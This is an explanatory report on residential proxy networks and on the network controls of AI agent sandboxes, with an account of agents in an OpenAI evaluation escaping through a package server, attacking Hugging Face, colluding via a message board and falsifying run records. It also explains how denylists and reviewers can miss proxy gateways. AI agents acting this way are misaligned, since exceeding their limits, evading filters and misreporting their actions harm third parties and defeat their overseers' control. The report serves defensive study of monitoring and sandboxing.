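*Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends using this history to investigate incidents. Almost all connections depend on DNS, and the log also covers devices that are hard to protect in other ways, such as factory equipment. Liu and Gibson work for Infoblox, which sells DNS security.

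A lookup doesn't show whether the device went on to connect, what it sent or who was responsible.

An organisation's logs can show an exit node's proxy software looking up the proxy company's servers, and the device may also look up websites that proxy customers want to visit. Sundvall and Brunsdon (2026), writing for Infoblox, explain that Infoblox therefore sees some of the domain names that proxy customers request through devices in its own customers' offices. Many of these names are suspicious or against the organisation's rules, so proxy use can set off a disproportionate number of security alerts.

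Tracing a lookup to the device that made it is slow and difficult, because Infoblox's resolvers may be many steps away from it. Infoblox can also miss lookups that devices send to outside resolvers over an encrypted connection. One customer had prevented this by blocking such connections and redirecting the lookups to Infoblox.

### Months of unexplained lookups

An Infoblox researcher noticed traces of Kimwolf before anyone could explain them. While searching the logs for signs of Aisuru, an older botnet, the researcher found a few domain names that several customers had looked up but didn't fit Aisuru's pattern. The researcher wrongly concluded that Aisuru's operators were probing misconfigured resolvers, and later called this a classic example of confirmation bias. After the January disclosure, Brundage supplied an exact timestamp that the researcher could match to the logs.

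Infoblox then searched its records for domain names connected with Kimwolf. About 5% of its cloud customers looked up at least one between 2 September and 3 October 2025. Nearly 25% did so between 1 October and early January, with a peak of 8% on a single day. The lookups stopped for about a month from early October. Synthient independently saw the same gap, so both companies were probably watching the same activity.

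The 25% is the share of customers with at least one lookup, not an infection rate. Infoblox warns that "a query means a scan was made, not that new devices were compromised". A lookup suggests that a device on the customer's network, perhaps an employee's phone, was an exit node through which Kimwolf's operators searched for other devices. The search would fail if the office had no unprotected TV boxes, and in many cases the customer's security settings stopped the lookup from succeeding. Because the figure counts customers rather than devices, one visitor's phone could put an organisation with 10,000 employees in the 25%.

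Over 20% of customers had looked up an IPIDEA server in a way that suggested they might have devices with its SDK. This is close to the Kimwolf figure, as expected if most of the scanning came through IPIDEA.

Infoblox's later figures are larger but harder to interpret. Sundvall and Brunsdon found that over 65% of customers had looked up names used "to access or orchestrate" residential proxy networks in 2026. The share was over 60% among government and banking customers, and over 90% among those in pharmaceuticals and in food and drink. Monthly lookups rose from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to over 500 billion in April 2026, and did not fall after Google's action against IPIDEA.

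The 65% includes both organisations that host exit nodes and organisations that pay to use proxies. Infoblox couldn't determine how much of the use was intentional. The service it saw most often, at over half of its customers, advertises proxies to businesses that collect AI training data, so some of those customers may have been paying for it. Some services also use names that resemble a competitor's, so it is less certain which service a lookup belongs to.

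Sudden changes are hard to interpret too. The number of customers looking up the IPIDEA server rose by 265% on 23 January, five days before Google announced its action. Infoblox asked several experts, and none could explain the jump.

### Exit nodes at universities and in governments

Synthient and Spur looked for exit nodes from outside the organisations, by checking which organisations hold the IP addresses that proxy services offer. This method works even if an organisation keeps no logs.

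*Kimwolf Botnet Lurking in Corporate, Govt. Networks* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Synthient found at least 33,000 affected addresses at universities and colleges and nearly 8,000 IPIDEA proxies in government networks. Spur examined IPIDEA and ten other services and found exit nodes in 298 government networks, many of them belonging to the US Department of Defense, and at 318 utilities, 166 healthcare companies or hospitals and 141 banks or other financial institutions. Synthient counted addresses, while Spur counted networks and organisations, so their totals can't be compared directly.

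Synthient's roughly 41,000 addresses are a tiny part of what IPIDEA offered. Many of those at universities probably belonged to students' own phones and computers, and Sundvall and Brunsdon suggest that some students willingly sell access to the campus network. Neither count shows what else an exit node could reach. Spur co-founder Riley Kilmer acknowledges that an organisation may keep such devices separate from its important systems.

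Even if nobody gets further into its network, an organisation can, like a household, be blamed for attacks that proxy customers make through its connection. It then has to prove that it was only the conduit, which takes time and may damage its reputation. Bitsight adds that business partners and security services may put its addresses on blocklists.

The risk depends on what proxy customers send. Synthient collected outbound traffic from the Popa botnet and concluded that most proxy traffic is abusive and that sellers overstate the role of AI. Video and media sites made up 41% of the targeted domains. Synthient infers with moderate confidence that much of this traffic was scraping, attempts to log in with stolen passwords and other automated activity. However, destinations alone aren't enough to distinguish these activities, and some of the scraping may have been for AI companies.

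### Why lists of gateways are incomplete

To stop its own machines from sending traffic through residential proxies, an organisation needs a list of gateways. Gateways should be easier to list than exit nodes, because a seller has to tell every customer where to connect, and because gateways are servers, which don't move between networks as phones do.

IPinfo mapped 104 endpoints of proxy providers to the networks that host them and ranked the top 29. iTnews reported that IPinfo's data also showed five brands linked to IPIDEA using the same network operator for their servers. This concentration helps defenders, because an unexplained connection to one of these networks is worth checking. But the networks also host ordinary websites, so an organisation that blocked all 29 would probably lose access to many services it needs. IPinfo uses this research to promote its proxy detection.

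The 104 endpoints in IPinfo's map can't represent every gateway. Bitsight knows of more than 150 proxy services, and Lumen counted about 400 gateways at NetNut alone. One endpoint may represent several servers, but the map would still leave out any service that IPinfo doesn't track.

Resale can put the same home address in many proxy pools, and IPinfo found some addresses in as many as 101. If each pool had its own gateway, a denylist that missed just one gateway would still leave a route to that home. Synthient also saw several large providers add Kimwolf devices to their pools, so a customer could have reached infected homes through a gateway with no obvious connection to the botnet.

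Gateways also change. After Google's action, two brands linked to IPIDEA lost nearly all their active addresses, and on 4 February their DNS entries disappeared. Their servers kept running, however, and the network resumed work without those names, so a list of the old names would have matched nothing.

For 24 days after the disruption, Bitsight couldn't see the IPIDEA services it was studying, because its research accounts had run out of data and it couldn't buy more while the sellers' websites were offline. When its access returned around 25 February, it counted 2.24 million exit nodes on the first day, compared with an earlier daily peak of 2.8 million. If Bitsight had removed the services' gateways from a denylist during those 24 days, the list would have been missing them when customers came back.

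### Hosting an exit node and being a customer

The Kimwolf lookups and the counts by Synthient and Spur are about organisations that host exit nodes. If an AI agent used a residential proxy, its operator's machine would be using the proxy service instead of hosting an exit node.

| | The organisation hosts an exit node | The organisation's machine is a proxy customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the websites | Strangers | The person or agent using the machine |
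| Likely lookups in the organisation's log | The proxy company's control servers, and often the websites strangers visit | The gateway, and sometimes the website |
| Address that the website sees | The organisation's | A household's, or another organisation's |
| Can a tracking company find it by sampling exit nodes? | Yes | No |
| Evidence in these cases | Kimwolf lookups, and the counts by Synthient and Spur | An unknown part of Infoblox's 65% |

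Exit node counts therefore don't show how often an organisation's machines use proxies, let alone how often an AI agent does so without permission. An operator also can't rely on Synthient or Spur to notice such an agent, because its machine's address never appears in a proxy pool.

DNS logs could also help detect agents that use residential proxies. The kind of log that recorded Kimwolf's scans would record a machine looking up a proxy gateway's name, if the lookup went through the organisation's resolver. A resolver that refuses listed names could stop the connection at that point. With agents, as with Kimwolf, the defender has to know which names matter. Infoblox had the Kimwolf entries for months and misread them until Synthient supplied the missing information. An operator that keeps logs of its agents' lookups could therefore at least search them again when somebody identifies a new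 gateway.

How suspicious a lookup is depends on the machine. In an office where staff bring their own phones, a free game may have looked up a proxy company's domain, and Infoblox's 65% suggests that such lookups are common. The same lookup from a server that only runs AI agents, with no visitors' phones or TV boxes connected, would be a good reason to investigate if the operator hasn't approved proxy use. It still wouldn't prove misalignment, because a software package could contain a proxy SDK or an employee could have configured the machine to use a proxy.

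### Why an inside address should not earn trust

Many organisations apply weaker checks to requests from their own networks because they assume outsiders can't send them. An exit node inside the network lets outsiders do so. Suppose a publisher lets anyone with a university IP address read its journals. A proxy customer whose traffic leaves through a student's phone on the campus network could read them too, and the visit would look like ordinary campus traffic in the publisher's log.

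The danger is greater for internal systems if the proxy service lets customers reach the local network. If a database accepts any request from inside that network, an outsider using an exit node there can get in as easily as an employee. Sean S. notes that the first intrusion may never appear in the logs at the network's edge, which many organisations watch most closely. Chad Seaman, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, told Krebs on Security that it is outdated to believe a local network is safe.

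The problem also affects employees working from home. Bitsight warns that an employee's computer can give attackers an authenticated path into the company's network if it is an exit node while connected to the company's VPN.

Sellers' fixes reduce the risk but don't remove it. Sean S. reports that several of the filters Spur examined failed, and argues that the restrictions have to be built into the proxy software on the device. Much of that software is in cheap hardware and other companies' apps, which are unlikely to all be updated.

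The alternative is zero trust. As Rose and colleagues describe it, an organisation trusts no device or service implicitly and bases access on identity and context instead of location. A request from the office network would need the same proof of identity as one from a café. This doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's login, so Sean S. also recommends keeping personal devices separate from company systems. An IP address can still inform the decision, for example when an employee's account suddenly appears in another country, but it shouldn't be enough to grant access.

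## What a residential proxy changes for an agent sandbox

An AI agent in a sandbox can use a residential proxy only if the sandbox lets it connect to the proxy gateway. That depends on the sandbox's default network settings and any changes the operator has made. Four companies describe these settings in detail: OpenAI for its coding agent Codex, Anthropic for its coding agent Claude Code, Docker for its sandboxes, and NVIDIA for OpenShell, its sandbox software for agents.

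### Default network access

Codex starts without network access. On a developer's own computer, the operating system enforces this, and Codex has to ask before it runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version, a setup script with full internet access first downloads the software a task needs. Codex then deletes any passwords and keys stored for the setup, and the agent starts work offline.

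Users can loosen the restrictions in both the cloud and local versions of Codex. For cloud tasks, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three options: an allowlist that starts empty, a ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains that programmers often need, or no restriction. On a developer's computer, the network switch and the filter are separate settings. Turning on the network without the filter gives the agent's commands unrestricted access, so a single change moves Codex from its strictest arrangement to its loosest. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how companies can prevent this by setting the rules centrally.

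Claude Code's defaults depend on where it runs. Cloud sessions run on virtual computers managed by Anthropic, and a new session can reach only package servers and other development sites on an allowlist. All its internet traffic passes through a proxy that Anthropic operates. On a user's own computer, the network sandbox is optional. By default, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, but the user can choose to approve actions personally instead. Anthropic describes the reviewing model as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

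Claude Code's optional built-in sandbox covers shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) but not the program's other tools. Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox, still a research preview, that encloses the whole program and blocks network access until the user lists allowed destinations.

Docker makes the user choose before the first sandbox runs. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets:

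- "Open" allows all outbound traffic.
- "Balanced", which is highlighted in the menu, allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services, and blocks everything else.
- "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the provider of the agent's own AI model, until the user allows it.

Traffic can leave the sandbox only through a proxy on the user's computer. Because this proxy is outside the sandbox, the agent can't change its rules, according to Docker's *AI governance*.

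OpenShell denies all outbound connections by default. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that each rule names a destination, a port and the programs that may connect to it, so an operator can let a package manager reach a package server but not the agent's other programs. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks every connection. In one common set-up, the agent's container has no network connection of its own, only a private channel to the supervisor.

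| Product | Default | Where the rule is enforced | What the operator can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | No network access for the agent | The operating system, or OpenAI's cloud containers | Approvals, tool results and network decisions, if logging is on |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | Allowlist of development sites | Anthropic's proxy | Tool use, if export is on; Anthropic also logs all operations |
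| Claude Code, on the user's computer | No network sandbox; a model or the user reviews actions | Claude Code itself; the operating system if the sandbox is on | Tool use, if export is on |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user chooses, with an allowlist highlighted | A proxy on the user's computer, outside the sandbox | Destination, matching rule, time last seen and number of requests |
| OpenShell | Nothing allowed | A supervisor outside the agent's environment | Program, destination, rule and decision for each connection |

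Other products allow internet access by default. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each sandbox outbound access unless the customer restricts it. The cloud agents of the coding tool Cursor also start with internet access.

Docker's defaults have become stricter. Docker's *Network policies*, which documents an older version, describes a default that allowed access to the whole public internet and blocked only private networks. Docker has since deprecated the older commands. Its hosted platform now denies all network access by default, but Docker notes that accounts created before the change still default to allowing it.

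Setting names can also mislead. Docker's older documentation called the permissive mode "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode", the reverse of the usual meaning. The safest way for an operator to find out which kind of filter it has is to request an unlisted destination and see whether the request goes through.

### Traffic that the main filter doesn't cover

The allowlist may not include everything an agent can reach. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to the code-hosting site GitHub goes through a separate Anthropic proxy, whatever the allowlist contains. So does traffic for connectors, which run through Anthropic's servers and link the agent to outside services such as a company's document store. Sessions can also reach any outside service for which the operator has stored a key, even if it isn't on the allowlist.

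These exceptions are limited. The GitHub proxy, for example, refuses requests about repositories the user hasn't attached to the session. None of these exceptions leads to a residential proxy by itself, but a company might connect its agent to a web-scraping service that uses home IP addresses, and the allowlist wouldn't show this. Anthropic advises users to turn off any connector they don't need.

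Web search is another partial exception. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the agent can read about a website without visiting it. This gives the agent some of the information it needs at much lower risk than an open connection.

A sandbox may also record violations of a rule without stopping them. OpenShell lets operators restrict what an agent can do at a destination it is allowed to reach, for example by letting it read data but not change it. By default, OpenShell logs a request that breaks such a restriction and then forwards it. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to test new rules and then switching to blocking. If the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep forwarding these requests. It blocks unlisted destinations in both modes.

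Finally, an allowlist is only as safe as the services on it, because an agent that takes over one of them gains whatever access it has, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026).

### Allowlist, denylist and open access

An enforced allowlist blocks a proxy gateway like any other unlisted destination, even if the seller renames the gateway every day and keeps its reputation clean. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to allow outbound traffic only to approved endpoints.

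The weak point is the approval of new destinations. OpenShell shows the operator each unlisted destination the agent requests, and an approval lasts until someone deletes the sandbox. Internally, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A second AI agent approves low-risk requests so that staff are interrupted less often.

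Any reviewer, human or AI, would find it hard to spot a proxy gateway, because its name may look like that of an ordinary web service and an agent can usually give a plausible reason for needing such a service. OpenAI's reviewing agent checks requests for signs of data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security and destructive actions, but a first connection to an unknown server may show none of these. Reviewers are more likely to catch a gateway if they ask why the task needs that particular destination, not only whether it looks dangerous.

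A denylist or reputation filter blocks the connection to a proxy gateway only if the gateway is on its list, and lists of gateways are incomplete. If the gateway isn't listed, the agent can also use it to reach websites that the filter would otherwise block, because the filter detects only the connection to the gateway. For instance, a company's block on file-sharing sites would no longer work. Any relay, residential or not, would have this effect.

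If the sandbox has open internet access, nothing blocks the agent from connecting to the proxy gateway. The operator can only monitor the traffic and react, and the agent may have finished what it was doing by the time someone reads the log.

| Setting | Can the agent reach the gateway? | What any relay would add | What a home address adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced allowlist | Only if someone approves it | Nothing | Nothing |
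| Denylist or reputation filter | Yes, if the list doesn't contain it | Access to sites that the denylist blocks | The websites see a household |
| Open access | Yes | The operator may not see which sites the agent visits | The websites see a household |

A residential proxy can hide the source of an agent's traffic from outsiders only if the agent already has some way to send traffic out of its sandbox. It doesn't open a closed sandbox, so it is most useful to a misaligned agent in the most permissive sandboxes.

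Many agents can't do their jobs behind an allowlist. An agent that researches suppliers or compares prices, for example, has to visit websites that nobody could list in advance. The operator can still limit the potential damage by keeping passwords and confidential files out of any sandbox with open access. It can also send all the traffic through one point that it controls. E2B, for instance, lets customers route a sandbox's permitted traffic through a proxy they run and log it there. The agent can still browse freely, but it can't edit the log as long as the proxy is outside the sandbox.

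### What the operator can see

If an agent reaches a gateway, the operator can in principle see that connection. The agent has to tell the gateway which website it wants, and if it encrypts that instruction, the operator's log records only the gateway, not the final website.

Some filters can decrypt the outer layer of encryption. By default, OpenShell's proxy decrypts web traffic as it leaves the sandbox, reads the requests and encrypts them again. Programs in the sandbox accept this because OpenShell has set them up to trust its certificate. The proxy also requires the website named in a request to match the server the program is connecting to. An ordinary request to a web proxy names one website but goes to another company's server, so this check should refuse it even if the gateway were on the allowlist, though NVIDIA doesn't discuss that case. OpenShell's proxy can't check traffic that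 the operator has told it to relay unread or traffic that doesn't use web protocols, but both still need a permitted destination.

Even without decryption, an operator can learn something from how much data an agent sends and when, but products differ in how well they record this. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* shows a timestamped entry for each connection, with the program that opened it. The traffic log in Docker's *Monitoring policies* has one line per destination, with the number of requests and the time of the last one, so an operator couldn't tell whether a thousand requests were sent in a minute or over a week. It also has no column for the amount of data, so one request could be a short message or a large file.

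| | Enforced allowlist | Denylist that lacks the gateway | Open access without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Recorded as a refused attempt | Recorded as an allowed connection | Recorded only if the network keeps its own log |
| Final website | None reached | Usually hidden | Usually hidden |
| Amount of data | None sent | Depends on the filter's log | Depends on the network's log |
| Timing | Time of the attempt | Times of some or all connections | Depends on the network's log |

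The refused attempt in the first column deserves attention, though an operator might ignore it because the allowlist worked and no harm followed. If an agent with a narrow task tried to reach a residential proxy, the operator would want to know why before giving it wider access. Most refused connections will mean little, because agents also run into filters for innocent reasons, such as trying to install a missing package.

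GitLab says that a server that supplies software packages has monotonous traffic, with short connections and small downloads, and suggests alerts for connections that stay open or send out data in bulk. Alerts for departures from normal traffic should also work for an agent that only edits code, but they would work poorly for one that browses the web all day, because almost any pattern could be part of its job.

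### Payments

These network logs aren't designed to record payments, so an operator would have to look for payments in its own accounts. If the agent paid for proxy access with a company card, the charge would appear on the statement, perhaps weeks later and under an unfamiliar name. If it used a proxy account the company already had, the only trace might be slightly higher usage on the seller's bill. The operator could see a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet only if it knew about the wallet.

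Limiting what the agent can spend is easier than finding the payment afterwards. Anthropic and NVIDIA both let an agent use a paid service without giving it the key. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy adds the key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, and only for services the operator has named. NVIDIA's OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder that works only at approved destinations. The agent can still run up a bill at a service it is allowed to use, but it can't take the key and use it elsewhere.

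### The agent's recorded actions

The log of an agent's own actions is often the best source on why a connection happened. OpenAI describes how its security team uses Codex logs alongside alerts from ordinary security software. The alerts flag unusual events on a computer, such as an unexpected connection. The Codex logs record what the user asked for, which tools the agent used, what it asked permission to do and what the network filter decided. An AI system examines these first and passes its analysis to the security team, which distinguishes expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats.

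When an agent uses a residential proxy, the network log might contain only an unfamiliar server's name. The agent's log might contain the command that opened the connection and the task the agent was working on. An agent told to check how a shop's prices look from Texas has an obvious reason to want an address there, while one told to fix a bug doesn't.

Many operators won't have such a log, because detailed records are off by default. Codex exports nothing until the operator turns export on, and even then it omits the text of users' prompts unless the operator chooses to include it. Claude Code's export is also optional. Anthropic says the export normally includes the tool's name, how long it ran and the size of its input and result, but includes the full command only if the operator enables detailed logging. These defaults are reasonable because commands and prompts can contain passwords,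 private data and unreleased code.

Logs can also be lost. OpenShell keeps three days of log files in temporary storage, so an operator has to copy them elsewhere before they are overwritten or the sandbox is deleted. Claude Code's cloud sessions send their records out through the session's own network connection, so the filter may block them if the operator hasn't put the collecting server on the allowlist. Docker offers audit logs that record who triggered each decision, when, and which rule applied. According to Docker's *Audit logging*, these require a paid subscription and an organisation-wide policy, and they stay on the machine that produced them.

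Another weakness of an action log is that it records only what the agent's software reports. If the agent starts another program, the log may contain the command that started it but not everything the program did. A filter outside the sandbox records connections independently of the agent's software. Discrepancies between the two records are worth investigating, such as traffic to a server that no logged command accounts for.

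### Agents that use home addresses with permission

An agent that uses a residential proxy isn't necessarily misaligned. Some companies that sell hosted browsers or web scraping deliberately use home IP addresses, and so do the makers of two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested.

An agent using a hosted browser sends instructions to the company that runs the browser, and that company chooses the route to the website. The agent doesn't connect to a proxy gateway itself. The sandbox's log shows a connection to the browser company, which the operator has probably put on the allowlist, while the website's log shows a visit from a household IP address. An investigator who saw only the website's log couldn't distinguish this visit from one by an agent that had secretly bought proxy access.

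What makes the difference is the operator's permission, and the traffic contains no sign of that. An operator investigating an alarm can start with its own records:

1. Did someone in the company open the proxy or browser account, and for which agents?
2. Does the current task need a home address, or at least access to the websites in question?
3. Do the times and amounts of traffic fit the task, and did the agent try another route first and get refused?

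An unknown account or a series of refused attempts would be much stronger evidence of misalignment than the use of a proxy alone. But the agent might still have misread its instructions, or followed hidden instructions that somebody put on a web page to manipulate it. The operator should cut off the connection whatever the cause, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

Operators can also reduce false alarms by confining approved proxy use to a few designated sandboxes. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 sandboxes use residential proxies with permission and one other uses them without. If the company can't tell which use is approved, only one in 51 alarms comes from unapproved use. If it knows which 50 are approved, it can ignore their expected connections and investigate the remaining one. The designated sandboxes still need monitoring, because an agent in one of them could use the approved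 proxy account for something else.

Adding a hosted browser to an allowlist also gives the agent access to most of the web if the browser company will fetch any page on request. An operator who wants to keep access narrow has to limit which sites the hosted browser can visit, or switch to a company that offers such limits.

Permission from the operator doesn't mean that the households agreed, nor that the website would welcome the visit.

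### Agents that identify themselves

Some website owners would rather know which visitors are agents and decide what each may do. Web Bot Auth is a scheme that uses digital signatures to identify agents.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its website.
2. The operator's software uses the private key to sign each request that the agent sends. The signature covers the name of the website being visited and expires after a while, so that nobody can copy it and use it on another site.
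3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from somebody who holds the operator's private key.

A signature is more flexible than a published list of IP addresses because it travels with the request. An agent whose traffic comes from a household in Ohio can still prove which company runs it. An operator with a good reason to use a home address, such as checking what local customers see, could do so openly. Many proxy customers wouldn't want to, since they pay for a home address so that websites don't treat them as automated.

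A signature identifies who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't show what the agent is trying to do. If a misaligned agent misbehaved while using its operator's signing software, the website would receive a valid signature from a respectable company. The website's owner would still know at once whom to contact.

The scheme can do little about agents that don't sign their requests. People's browsers don't sign theirs either, so a website that blocked unsigned requests would block nearly all its human visitors. An unsigned request from a home address could come from the resident, from an agent whose maker hasn't adopted the scheme, or from an agent that is hiding. A website can require signatures only where it expects no human visitors, such as on an interface built for software.

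An operator can make it harder for its own agents to send unsigned requests by letting traffic leave the sandbox only through a service that signs every request, and by keeping the private key outside the sandbox. An agent then can't reach a website anonymously just by leaving out the signature. This again requires an enforced allowlist. If the sandbox has open access, an agent could send signed requests for its assigned work and unsigned ones through a residential proxy for everything else.

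## Two incidents of unauthorised internet access by AI agents

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do, so it relied heavily on the sandboxes to contain the agents.

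Seven months earlier, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had reported a smaller incident. A firewall had flagged unrequested outbound traffic from machines they were using to train a model called ROME.

### What OpenAI's sandbox should have blocked

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents that needed web pages for their tasks viewed them through a central service that enforced the company's restrictions. Agents could also install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network, so they did not need to contact public servers directly.

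OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and traffic that it couldn't see properly or trace to a particular model. The last of these is close to the definition of covert egress.

The package server had its own internet access so that it could download software, and the agents exploited flaws in it to make it send requests on their behalf. This failure fits GitLab's warning that an allowlist is only as safe as the services on it.

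### Warnings from May to July

Agents in a training run first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and saw that an agent was using the server to exchange messages with others. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't know about the message board or its significance.

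On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about systematic probing of machines on the research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

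The decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and staff who see an attack during an evaluation may assume it's part of the exercise. But the probing was outside the exercise, and the responders had enough information to know that.

Heavy agent activity brought the package server down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident. This time they quickly took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and they had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident.

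The server had been repaired, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way onto the internet. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A day later, OpenAI's outbound filter blocked another agent's attempt to reach the internet, but that agent then got through using the package server.

| Signal at OpenAI | What staff did | Time from signal to action |
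|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: a team sees disallowed internet access | Did not stop the agents from using the package server | About 40 days, until the server went offline for other reasons |
| 27 June: alert about probing of the research network | Traced it to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue | 8 days, until the server went offline |
| 5 July, 19:50 UTC: responders find signs of a compromised package server | Took it offline and rebuilt it | 5 hours 26 minutes until the new server was running |
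| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about unusual use of access rights | Began stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These times come from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's response.

### Hugging Face noticed first

On 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

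The company's security tools did produce alerts. According to the company's explanation, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, these weren't enough because nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. The attack was also very fast. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July.

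According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected them and exposed the intrusion. The security team then cut the attackers' network access, and the last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

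A filter based on reputation would have been little help. The agents passed instructions and results through public services, including text-sharing sites and Hugging Face's own datasets, and such services have excellent reputations, as noze points out. The agents worked from a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, so they had an outside address without needing anyone's home connection.

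When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not who ran them or which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

### The alert that led back to OpenAI

OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, was about agents that were already attacking its own research systems. Much of the damage inside OpenAI that day happened in the five and a half hours between this alert and when staff began to stop the evaluation. In that time, the agents took full control of a machine, created another administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

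On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The responders and Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

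The evidence that OpenAI describes as making this link did not include any visitor's IP address. If the agents had sent their traffic through a residential proxy, Hugging Face would have seen household IP addresses, but the stolen credentials and the storage account would still have pointed to OpenAI. So would the server's name, if it appeared in the agents' commands or files.

A proxy could also have made the attack harder to reconstruct. Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' logs from the rented machine at Modal and used them to work out what had happened. An exit node in a home only passes traffic on, so it would not have held similar logs. The agents would still have needed a machine somewhere to work from, but Hugging Face might not have found it.

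### Would reading the agents' reasoning have helped?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can have another AI system check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI was already doing this for much of its training and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not for the evaluations in this incident. It later found that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

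That is plausible because the agents were often explicit. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and then continued. A monitor would have had little to infer from such a sentence.

However, OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this check, and it tested the system it had in place after the incident. When it reviewed past training runs, the company also used what it had learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the system in the check benefited from that work, this incident was easier for it to catch than an unfamiliar one will be. The monitor's usefulness in daily operation also depends on how often it would page staff about harmless runs.

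An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff investigated it correctly and then let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has therefore changed its rules for responding as well as its monitoring:

- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after it finds concerning activity.
- The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
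- OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

Under the new pause rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Confirming that an alert is genuine doesn't give them a reason to continue. If staff had been paged at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have led to a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. Both comparisons assume that OpenAI would have classed the alerts as severe. The two alerts also came from ordinary security software, whereas OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors.

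The company has changed its sandboxes too. High-risk tasks are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a store of saved web content that some tasks need. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the group of machines it runs on. Either layer should still block an agent that gets through the other. OpenAI also monitors its approved connections for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

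In July, these controls would have had to stop the agents before they took over the machine at Modal, because an agent that controls a machine elsewhere can connect to a proxy gateway from there without the connection crossing its operator's network. The operator's log would record only the agent's traffic to that machine or, in this case, to the package server.

### Records that agents tried to falsify

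METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the incident and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents worked out how to make the record of a run show a different command from the one they had executed, which is a reason for caution about relying on an agent's own log. METR found such falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

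OpenAI gives a more reassuring account. It reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, and that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the test's automated scorer rather than human reviewers. It also says the agents openly discussed the deception in their reasoning.

The two accounts may describe different copies of the record, since a command can look false in one log and correct in another. Either account is a reason to keep a separate network log outside the agent's control.

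### The ROME training runs

The Alibaba-affiliated developers of ROME discovered their incident through such a log. ROME is an openly available model for agents that write code and use other software. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), mostly a technical report on the training system, describes the incident.

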